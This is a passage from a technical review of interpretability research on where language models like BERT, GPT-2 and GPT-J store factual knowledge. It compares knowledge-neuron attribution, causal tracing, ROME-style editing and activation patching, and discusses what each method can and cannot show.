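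The paraphrase filter probably favors upper layers too. Geva and colleagues found that neurons that respond to surface patterns are mostly in lower layers, and these neurons are less likely to pass the cut-off on several wordings of a fact.

Shilov and colleagues avoided competition between layers by taking five neurons from each, but this means a layer's neurons make the list even if that layer contributes nothing. It would be simple to add each layer's total to Dai and colleagues' profile, which takes one extra run per layer with all its neurons at the blank set to zero.

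Depth can also distort comparisons between scoring methods. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports that in Llama and Qwen models, integrated gradients selects mostly from early to middle layers, while scores based on weight size select mostly from later ones. It therefore includes a control that matches the selections by layer.

### Comparisons that change one thing at a time

BERT and GPT-2 XL also differ in size and training. If BERT's training on masked words explained the conflict, other models trained that way should lack the early site at the subject.

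*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) provides the closest test. Masked diffusion models learn to predict masked tokens from the context on both sides, as BERT does, but they generate text by filling in a fully masked answer over several steps. Park and Jo compared two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with GPT-like models of similar size and the same depth. Dream started from the weights of its counterpart, Qwen2.5-7B, so it may have inherited some of that model's structure. LLaDA is the more informative case because it was trained from scratch.

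In all four models, causal tracing found an early-to-middle site at the last subject token, where MLPs dominate, and a late site at the answer position, where attention dominates. So training a model to fill in masks does not by itself move the subject site to the top layers. But the early peaks were weaker in the diffusion models than in their counterparts. For facts the models predicted with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as Llama-3-8B's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's.

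Park and Jo then kept the diffusion models fixed and changed the method. They multiplied each MLP output by its gradient, and separately set the MLP outputs in ten adjacent layers to zero at the last subject token. They averaged the gradient scores over the same ten-layer windows, then calculated each method's rank correlation with causal tracing.

| Compared with causal tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
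|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| MLP outputs set to zero | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The gradient score was also strongest at the last subject token, which is good evidence that gradient methods can find the early site when researchers score the subject's tokens. This favors token position over attribution method as an explanation for the conflict, although the evidence concerns whole MLP outputs in much larger models than BERT. Overlapping windows also smooth the profiles, which makes high correlations more likely.

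Gradient methods do not always agree with tracing this well. Meng and colleagues applied integrated gradients to several facts in GPT-2 XL and got scattered maps that did not highlight the last subject token or the middle MLPs. They plotted the length of the vector of scores at each state, which does not show whether individual contributions help or hurt the answer. They also looked at single states, while their tracing maps for MLPs and attention used ten-layer windows.

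*Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Chun and Hur, 2024) compared the methods on GPT-2 XL over 500 prompts. Chun and Hur used Dai and colleagues' integrated gradients formula but scored every token position and averaged the scores by layer. To edit a single layer, they chose layer 1 using integrated gradients and layer 17 using causal tracing. The same formula had identified layers near the top of BERT, whereas layer 1 is near the bottom of GPT-2 XL. The two studies used different models, token positions and ways of summarizing a layer, so comparing them cannot show which difference was responsible.

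Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, adapted the same score to Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They used two sets of questions, one with 552 from six school subjects and one with 600 in six languages. They made the questions multiple-choice so that the model had to answer with a single letter.

They made two corrections for neurons that score highly on many questions. If a neuron passes the cut-off on $k$ of $N$ questions, they multiply its score by

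$$\log\frac{N}{k+1}$$

which shrinks as $k$ grows. They also drop any neuron that passes on more than 30% of the questions. With 552 questions, a neuron that passes on ten has its score multiplied by 3.9, and one that passes on 150 by 1.3.

The remaining neurons, about 13 per question for school subjects and 15 for languages, were mainly in layers 15 to 18 and around layer 30. On maps of the network, neurons for the same school subject formed visible regions in layers 10 to 15, while those for languages were more scattered. The neurons dropped for being too common were mostly in the top layers. One in layer 31 promoted "in", "and" and "to", and others promoted the option letters "B" and "C".

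Removing these common neurons made the remaining selection more specific to each question. When Chen, Dejl and Toni set the selected neurons for school subjects to zero, the probability of the right answer changed 5.6 times as much on the related question as on unrelated ones. Without the filter, the ratio was 1.8. But the filter also changes the layer profile, because it removes neurons mainly from the top layers. Part of the activity in those layers also comes from the task, since something in the model has to promote the answer letter, such as "B".

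Dai and colleagues' paraphrase filter does not compare facts in this way. Some of BERT's top-layer neurons could be of this general kind, but few can be common to every prompt, because facts of different relations share few neurons.

The layer with the strongest effect can also change with the kind of knowledge, even when the model, method and type of token position stay the same. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing on four models, with prompts that expressed a rule as a formula, a verbal description or a particular instance. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4 and instances in layers 13 to 15, all at the last subject token.

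| Study | Model | Method | Position | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | BERT-base, 12 layers | Integrated gradients, neurons above a cut-off | The blank | Topmost |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Causal tracing of MLPs | Last subject token | Centered on 17 |
| Chun and Hur | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Integrated gradients, layer averages | All tokens | 1 |
| Chen, Dejl and Toni | Llama-2-7B, 32 layers | Integrated gradients, common neurons removed | Presumably the last token | 15 to 18 and around 30 |
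| Park and Jo | LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B | Tracing, gradients and zeroing of MLPs | Last subject token | Early to middle |
| *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing* | GPT-J, 28 layers | Causal tracing | Last subject token | 2 to 4 for rules, 13 to 15 for instances |

The most direct way to settle the original conflict would be to score BERT-base's neurons at every token with Dai and colleagues' method, then run causal tracing on the same prompts. If the highest-scoring neurons at "Ireland" are mostly in the middle layers and those at the blank are mostly in the top layers, token position explains much of the difference. If both groups are mostly in the top layers, the model or its training matters more than Park and Jo's results suggest.

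### Does the traced layer show where an edit will work?

Meng and colleagues had a second argument for the middle layers. They developed an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), that changes the second weight matrix of one MLP. It takes the MLP's activations at the last subject token as a key $k_*$, finds an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model give a new answer, and changes the matrix $W$ so that the key produces this vector:

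$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The matrix $C$ describes which keys usually occur together, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between the old output and the new one. Using $C$ limits the damage to other associations. (Meng and colleagues write the matrix to the left of the vector, the reverse of Dai and colleagues' notation.)

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits generalized best to paraphrases when made at the last token of the subject, with the best results at layer 18, close to the peak in causal tracing. The paper interprets this as confirmation that the middle-layer MLPs store the facts.

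But they compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact predicts where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each at several of the model's 28 layers (numbered from 1). Causal tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. For example, tracing effects peaked at layers 1 to 3 for some facts and at layers 16 to 20 for others.

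Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. They then calculated how much of the variation in this score is predictable from the edited layer, the tracing effect at that layer, or both.

| Predictor | Variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once we know the layer, the tracing effect adds only 0.1 percentage points. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

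The 94.7% needs some caution because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at that layer. At the other layers, scores were so high that there was little variation for causal tracing to predict, and knowing where a fact is stored could not improve them much.

Hase and colleagues largely answer this objection with other experiments. They used three more editing methods, including ordinary training restricted to one or five layers. Besides inserting a false answer, they also tried edits meant to bring back the model's answer to the corrupted prompt, erase the right answer, strengthen it, or force it to appear despite noise on the subject. The last task closely resembles causal tracing. The table gives the variation explained by the layer alone, then by the layer and tracing effect together.

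| Goal | ROME | Training five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7% → 94.8% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| Bring back the answer given under noise | 29.4% → 31.0% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| Erase the right answer | 85.7% → 85.8% | 69.8% → 70.0% |
| Strengthen the right answer | 88.0% → 88.0% | 42.4% → 43.6% |
| Force the right answer under noise | 42.2% → 42.5% | 63.4% → 66.6% |

Even where the layer explained less than half of the variation, causal tracing explained little more. It added at most 3.2 points, on the task most like tracing. For paraphrases, where ROME was far from perfect, tracing added 2.4 points.

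The result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so diffuse storage does not fully explain it. When Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs at the subject to zero instead of using causal tracing, the size of the resulting drop did not predict editing success either.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. This would mean that many layers could store a fact but only some do, and it would explain why a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was originally stored. In their view, causal tracing shows where information about the fact is present during processing, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer, so they do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They tested only two models and short English prompts about simple facts.

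Later studies support the distinction, but causal tracing still has some practical value. In Chun and Hur's comparison, ROME inserted the new answer 99.9% of the time at layer 17, chosen by tracing, and 65.6% of the time at layer 1, chosen by integrated gradients. ROME also preserved more unrelated answers with tracing (67.8%) than with integrated gradients (56.9%). MEMIT, a related method that edits several layers at once, preserved more with integrated gradients (88.0%) than with tracing (81.9%). Chun and Hur's conclusion that integrated gradients better preserves unrelated knowledge therefore holds only for MEMIT.

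In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried editing every layer for every fact in three models and found that using one well-chosen layer for all facts usually works almost as well as choosing the best layer for each. With GPT-2 XL on Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset, edits succeeded 98.7% of the time with the fixed layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where the rates were 82.6% and 89.0%, and the layer chosen by tracing reached only 68.9%. The best layers depended much more on the model than on the dataset.

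This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the layer matters and the tracing effect for an individual fact hardly does. Datta and colleagues also propose a faster way to find a good layer. For each layer $L$, they compute one gradient for the old answer and one for the new answer with respect to the layer's weights $\theta_L$, and multiply them:

$$\phi_L = \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old})^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new})$$

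Here $\ell$ is the model's prediction error. They sum the results over a sample of facts and edit the layer with the highest total. On GPT-2 XL, editing this layer beat editing the one chosen by tracing in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and editing method, by about 2% on average. Tracing's choice still beat a random layer. Because the new score includes the new answer, it measures how suitable a layer is for a particular kind of edit, and a layer can score high without storing the old fact.

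*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) applies a stricter test to attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step. Earlier work had linked a small set of heads to truthfulness. The best change the paper found to those heads steered the model about as well as training the whole model, but the best changes to 16 randomly chosen heads were often just as effective. Heads that steer behavior may differ from MLPs that recall facts, but the result shows why an edit at a suspected location needs to be compared with edits elsewhere.

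Park and Jo found that the relation between tracing and editing depended on the diffusion model. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and editing success, averaged over facts, had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits continued to work well in later layers where the tracing effect had already declined. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by testing edits in them.

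## Whether the selected neurons store the fact

Dai and colleagues start from the hypothesis that feed-forward layers store facts, and they test it on the neurons they selected. To store the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital, a neuron must link Ireland to Dublin in its own key and value weights. Most of their tests measure only whether the neuron is active on texts that express the fact or makes the correct answer more likely.

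### What zeroing can confirm

When neurons are scaled up from zero one at a time, each neuron's score equals the effect of zeroing it. Zeroing the highest-scoring neurons therefore confirms the calculation and adds only how their effects combine. The released code scales neurons together, which makes the test less circular, but a neuron that promotes city names in general would still pass it.

Doubling the activations adds little to what zeroing them already showed, even though it goes beyond the range that the score covers. Zhao and colleagues found that outputs respond roughly linearly to single neurons. If the response were exactly linear, doubling a neuron's activation would change the output by the same amount as zeroing it, in the opposite direction. Dai and colleagues report nearly equal and opposite effects, a fall of about 29% after zeroing and a rise of about 31% after doubling.

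New texts are a better test because the score does not depend on them. For Ireland's capital, the two selected neurons had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence calling Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and only 1.27 on one calling it an iconic destination. The masked word was "Dublin" both times, so the neurons don't respond only to Ireland or to a missing city name. But they could be responding to the words "capital and largest city of". Replacing Ireland with France would test this. If the activation stays high, the neurons respond to the relation, and the link to Dublin must come from somewhere else.

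### Editing and erasing

The revised study also includes a systematic version of the editing experiment. For each relation, Dai and colleagues took ten facts that BERT knew and tried to replace each answer with another of the same type, such as a different city. They left out neurons shared by 10% or more of the relation's facts. Then they subtracted the old answer's word vector from each remaining neuron's value vector and added eight times the new answer's word vector. BERT dropped its old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the new one in 34.4%. When they edited the same number of random neurons, the rates were 4.7% and 0%.

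This is evidence that the selected neurons are useful places to edit, but the edit would probably work even if their value vectors had never held anything about Dublin. Any neuron that is strongly active on the prompt will promote "Paris" once its value vector contains eight times the vector for "Paris". Most randomly chosen neurons are nearly inactive on the prompt, so the same change has little effect. A fairer control would use neurons that are equally active on the prompt but have low attribution scores.

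In another experiment, they took the 20 neurons that came up most often for a relation, set their value vectors to zero, and measured the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 1,450 means that BERT typically gave the right answer a probability of about 1 in 1,450.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | +1.1% |
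| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | +10.1% |

Erasing the neurons selected for a relation mostly damages predictions for that relation, which is the best evidence in the study that the neurons are specialized. But this shows specialization for a relation rather than an individual fact, and removing neurons that promote names of occupations in general could produce the same result. For two of the four relations, accuracy also had little room to fall, because BERT rarely predicted people's birthplaces or occupations correctly even before the erasure.

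The last column averages over all the other relations, so it doesn't show the most useful comparison. If the neurons for work location promote city names, erasing them should hurt predictions of birthplaces and capitals much more than predictions of, for example, official languages.

### The same method applied to grammar

If the procedure finds stored facts, it should behave differently when there is no fact to find. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the procedure to grammar. They used BLiMP, which contains pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". BERT had to fill in the determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those").

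The 1,000 sentence pairs for this task contained 283 different combinations of determiner and noun. The team inserted each combination into all 1,000 sentences, scored BERT's neurons with Dai and colleagues' formula, and applied the same two cut-offs. Each combination therefore had 1,000 contexts, far more than the handful of paraphrases available for a fact.

Two neurons stood out. Neuron 2096 in layer 10 was on the list for 93% of combinations with "this", 75% with "that", and none with "these" or "those". Neuron 1094 in layer 9 was on every list for "these" and "those" and on none for the singular words. The layers are numbered from 0, so layers 9 and 10 are the tenth and eleventh of BERT's 12 layers. The procedure also finds most of the neurons for facts in these layers.

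Choosing these two neurons involved some judgment. Neuron 1835 in layer 11 was on about 90% of the singular lists, but Niu and colleagues excluded it because it also scored very highly on 3% of the lists for "these" and suppressing it did not separate singular from plural well.

To compare grammar with facts without a cut-off, they introduced a measure of how similar the scores are across prompts. Each prompt's scores form a vector, which they scale to length 1. They put the $n$ vectors side by side in a matrix, find its largest singular value $\sigma_1$, and compute

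$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

If all the vectors point the same way, $\sigma_1^2$ is $n$ and $R^2$ is 1. If they are all perpendicular, $\sigma_1^2$ is 1, so the numerator and $R^2$ are both 0. When every pair of vectors has the same positive cosine similarity, $R^2$ equals that similarity, so we can read $R^2$ as a kind of average agreement between prompts.

| In BERT | Agreement of determiner and noun (8 tasks) | Facts (34 relations) |
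|---|---|---|
| Neurons shared by 70% of prompts | 1.9 to 9.8 | 0.2 to 29.0 |
| Share of prompts required to get 2 to 5 neurons | 62% to 78% | 52% to 96% |
| $R^2$ | 0.55 to 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.87 |

Grammar falls within the range for facts on all three measures. The figures for individual relations are less reliable than the ranges. In the published table, BERT's neuron counts and the relation codes next to them are both in alphabetical order (the counts run 1.5, 10.5, 14.9 and later 2.0), which suggests that someone sorted the two separately.

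The fact that both searches found neurons in similar layers is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because both looked only at the position of the blank, where high scores in the upper layers are likely regardless of what BERT has to predict.

### What the number neurons do

Suppressing the plural neuron made BERT less likely to choose each of the plural determiners tested, including "two", "both" and "several", which were not used to find the neuron. It also made BERT more likely to choose most of the singular determiners. Suppressing the singular neuron had the opposite but weaker effect.

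The effect extended beyond the rules of grammar. "Scattered" also became less likely without the plural neuron. "Scattered rioting" is correct, but the word occurs more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues found weaker effects of this kind for "any", "all" and "unified", and concluded that the neurons reflect how often words occur together.

The lists for other tasks support the same conclusion. Neither number neuron is on the lists for subject-verb agreement or for pronouns such as "themselves". But neurons 1178 (layer 10) and 2995 (layer 11) appear both when BERT has to predict a plural noun from its determiner and when it has to predict one from its verb. The neurons seem to be associated with the kind of word BERT must predict rather than with plurality anywhere in a sentence.

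Suppressing the selected neurons rarely changed which determiner BERT preferred. In the basic task, the share of correct choices fell from 100% to 94.8%, and in three variants it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite another team's tests, in which 1.66% to 47.86% of edits to knowledge neurons succeeded, depending on the model and dataset.

They also tested ROME, the method that edits one middle-layer MLP. The edits themselves worked at least 96% of the time, but their consequences often failed to follow:

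| Model | New answer carries over to a related word | New answer carries over to the reversed statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 52% | 24% to 25% |
| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 33% to 34% |

For the first column, Niu and colleagues changed a person's field from philosophy to linguistics, for example, and checked whether the model now preferred "linguist" to "philosopher". For the second, they taught the model that Ottawa is the capital of Italy and checked whether it preferred "Ottawa" to "Rome" when asked for Italy's capital.

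They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", which can often be described in linguistic terms but do not amount to knowledge. In their view, the selected neurons concentrate a lot of information, while the rest of the model determines the final output.

### The case for storage

Much of this is compatible with storage in a modest sense. A pattern that makes "Dublin" likely after "The capital of Ireland is" is a fact about Ireland in the only form needed to predict words. Niu and colleagues set a stricter standard for knowledge, expecting it to hold when words are replaced with synonyms or the relation is reversed, and they appeal to how philosophers have understood the term since Aristotle. Their results are compatible with the weaker claim that the weights contain the association.

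The result of the reversal test even fits the idea of a key-value memory fairly well, since such a memory looks up values by key and not the reverse. An edit to what follows "Ottawa" need not weaken a separate association from "Italy" to "Rome".

MLP neurons could store both grammar and facts, so finding grammar in them does not rule out facts. Geva and colleagues had already found neurons for word endings as well as for topics. The low number of changed choices is also weak evidence against storage, because BERT chose correctly almost every time to begin with and other neurons may supply the same information. But it does count against the claim that a fact is stored in just these two to five neurons.

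The grammar experiment shows that the procedure finds neurons that promote an answer, regardless of why the answer is right. Being selected therefore cannot be evidence that a neuron stores a fact. That evidence has to come from the neuron's specificity. The neurons selected in BERT are fairly specific, since facts of different relations share almost none of them, but GPT-2 looks quite different.

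### Neurons that recur from fact to fact

*Darkness Visible* (April 2026) examines the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, layer 11 counting from 0. It builds on *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), which identified seven neurons that are active on most tokens and an eighth, neuron 2123, that is mostly active when those seven are not. The later paper adds 19 neurons, for a group of 27 with general roles. Five of the 27 push toward "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma, and ten mainly hold back wrong candidates.

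These are the neurons that kept appearing in the integrated-gradients lists for unrelated facts, with about seven on the average list of 20. The paper acknowledges that the overlap would be less striking when compared with other influential neurons rather than with chance, but the recurrence is hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact has its own set of neurons.

The grammar study used the same model, so it provides independent support. Niu and colleagues' GPT-2 list includes neurons 1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer for "himself", and neuron 2173 for singular verbs. All four are among the eight neurons that were selected for at least 16 of the 20 factual prompts. A neuron that scores highly for "Paris", "Jupiter" and "himself" is unlikely to store any of them.

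Two interventions also gave evidence against the storage view. Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose on 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, and clearly fell on only one.

The other intervention, a transplant, copied the top 20 neurons' activations from one country's prompt into another's, for five pairs of countries. If these activations carried the fact, the first country's capital should have become more likely. Its probability moved by less than 0.02 percentage points, and no answer changed. This test avoids the circularity of zeroing, since the score doesn't measure what an activation does on another prompt. But the paper tested only five pairs and treats the result as illustrative.

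### Why zeroing could raise the probability

The 8-point rise is puzzling. If each score came from a path that varied only one neuron, and the top 20 scores were all positive, setting any one of these neurons to zero would have to lower the answer's probability, apart from numerical error. The rise has at least three possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the paper ranked the neurons by the size of their scores and ignored the sign. The top 20 would then include neurons that work against the answer, and removing them would help the model give it. This fits the paper's own account, that the neurons promote function words and removing them lets the model give the right answer. Such neurons should have negative scores for "Paris".

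A joint path is also possible, because a neuron can help while the others are weak and hurt once they reach their actual values. Suppose the answer's probability is

$$F = 0.6 + 0.4\,a\,(1 - 2b)$$

with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.8$, so $F = 0.36$. Setting $a$ to zero raises the probability to 0.60. But along the joint path, the gradient for $a$ is $0.4(1 - 1.6\alpha)$, which averages 0.08. So $a$ gets a positive score even though the answer would be better off without it.

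Interactions between neurons could produce the rise even if each neuron has a positive score when tested alone. Say the model gives equal weight to the right answer and to "the", "a" and "London", so each has a probability of 25%. One neuron triples the weight of "the" and cuts that of "a" to a third. A second neuron does the reverse, and each also doubles the weight of "London".

| Neurons set to zero | Weight of "the" | Weight of "a" | Weight of "London" | Probability of the right answer |
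|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| The first | 1/3 | 3 | 1/2 | 21% |
| The second | 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 21% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 31% |

Removing either neuron alone hurts because it upsets the balance between "the" and "a". Removing both keeps the balance and weakens "London". This explanation is less likely to account for a rise on 17 of 20 prompts because it requires a rather special arrangement. It cannot be ruled out, though, because some neurons in the group are active on almost exactly the same tokens.

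The paper does not state which path it used or whether it ranked neurons by sign or size, so the cause of the rise is unclear. If the ranking ignored the sign, the rise has little bearing on Dai and colleagues' neurons, because their cut-off keeps only positive scores. If a joint path is responsible, the problem affects their released code too. Printing the signed scores and zeroing each of the 20 neurons separately would resolve most of this uncertainty.

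The last MLP is also an unusual place to look for stored facts. In ordinary text, it lowers the average probability of the correct next token whenever at least five of the seven usually active neurons agree, which happens for 89% of tokens. Removing much of its output may therefore raise the probability of the right answer, however the neurons are chosen. The paper reports no comparison with 20 other strongly active neurons.

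### How far the GPT-2 result reaches

*Darkness Visible* concludes that facts reach the last layer through attention and that that layer's MLP only adjusts the prediction. In a separate test on 160 prompts, the summed contributions of the MLP's other neurons placed the right answer in the top ten for only 18 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals. This is good evidence that the last MLP does not supply the capitals by itself.

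This is not evidence that no MLP stores the fact, because attention can bring in information that an earlier MLP retrieved at the word "France", as Meng and colleagues propose. The paper's claim that ROME changes "routing decisions" and not stored facts is too strong for the same reason, since ROME usually edits middle layers at the subject of the sentence.

The experiment is also limited by its use of a single small model and of Wikipedia text to characterize the neurons. It kept 20 neurons from one layer and one wording, while Dai and colleagues searched the whole network and kept about four neurons that several wordings shared. The paper explicitly leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts. The GPT-2 result probably does not apply unchanged to BERT, given how rarely BERT's lists of neurons overlap between relations.

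### Effects through a dormant pathway

An intervention can change a model's answer as intended without revealing how the model normally produces that answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for activation patching, which runs a model on one prompt while copying some of its internal activity from another. They copied activity along a single direction, a weighted mix of many neurons.

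Their smallest example has three hidden units and returns its input. For an input $x$, the units are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

For the input 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). If we patch in activity from the input 5 along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, the values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had replaced the input. The patch used the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, while the third unit, which normally carries the signal, did not change.

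In each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a matrix compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should answer "Mary". They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP to make the model favor the other name. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed.

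| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |

In the hidden state, all three patches have similar effects, as expected if the direction carries information that the model uses. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on activity disconnected from the output, and patching the whole MLP slightly favors the right name. Replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers still left an even stronger direction to be found, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned.

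They got similar results for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching one learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the entire MLP activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention stops working without its disconnected part. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact.

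Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that the test can also flag a genuine direction as misleading. In the three-unit example, they removed the disconnected part from the third unit's direction, and the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8. However, they did not rescale the remainder to length 1, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the output returns to 5, but it also does so for the misleading direction. The test therefore does not distinguish the two directions in this network, although in GPT-2 it clearly separates the MLP from the hidden state.

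Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's actual answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a task, so a component that shifts the model's preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the layer 8 MLP, the learned direction contributes 46.7 and the whole state −8, so the rest must contribute roughly −55. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole state's effect instead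 of rewarding larger effects.

These experiments concern learned directions. Setting a single neuron to zero is safer in one respect, because it only removes output that the neuron was contributing. Editing a neuron lacks this advantage, because it can connect existing activity to a new output. Dai and colleagues do this when they add the vector for "Paris" to a neuron that is active on questions about Ireland, and the patch in the three-unit network does much the same.

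The addition rule also applies to lists of neurons, since neurons are perpendicular axes. Keeping only the highest-scoring neurons selects for large effects. For example, in Yu and Ananiadou's analysis of capitals, the positive and negative scores largely canceled out. A few neurons chosen for their positive scores can easily change the answer more than their whole layer does, so anyone testing such a list should also report the effect of patching the layer.
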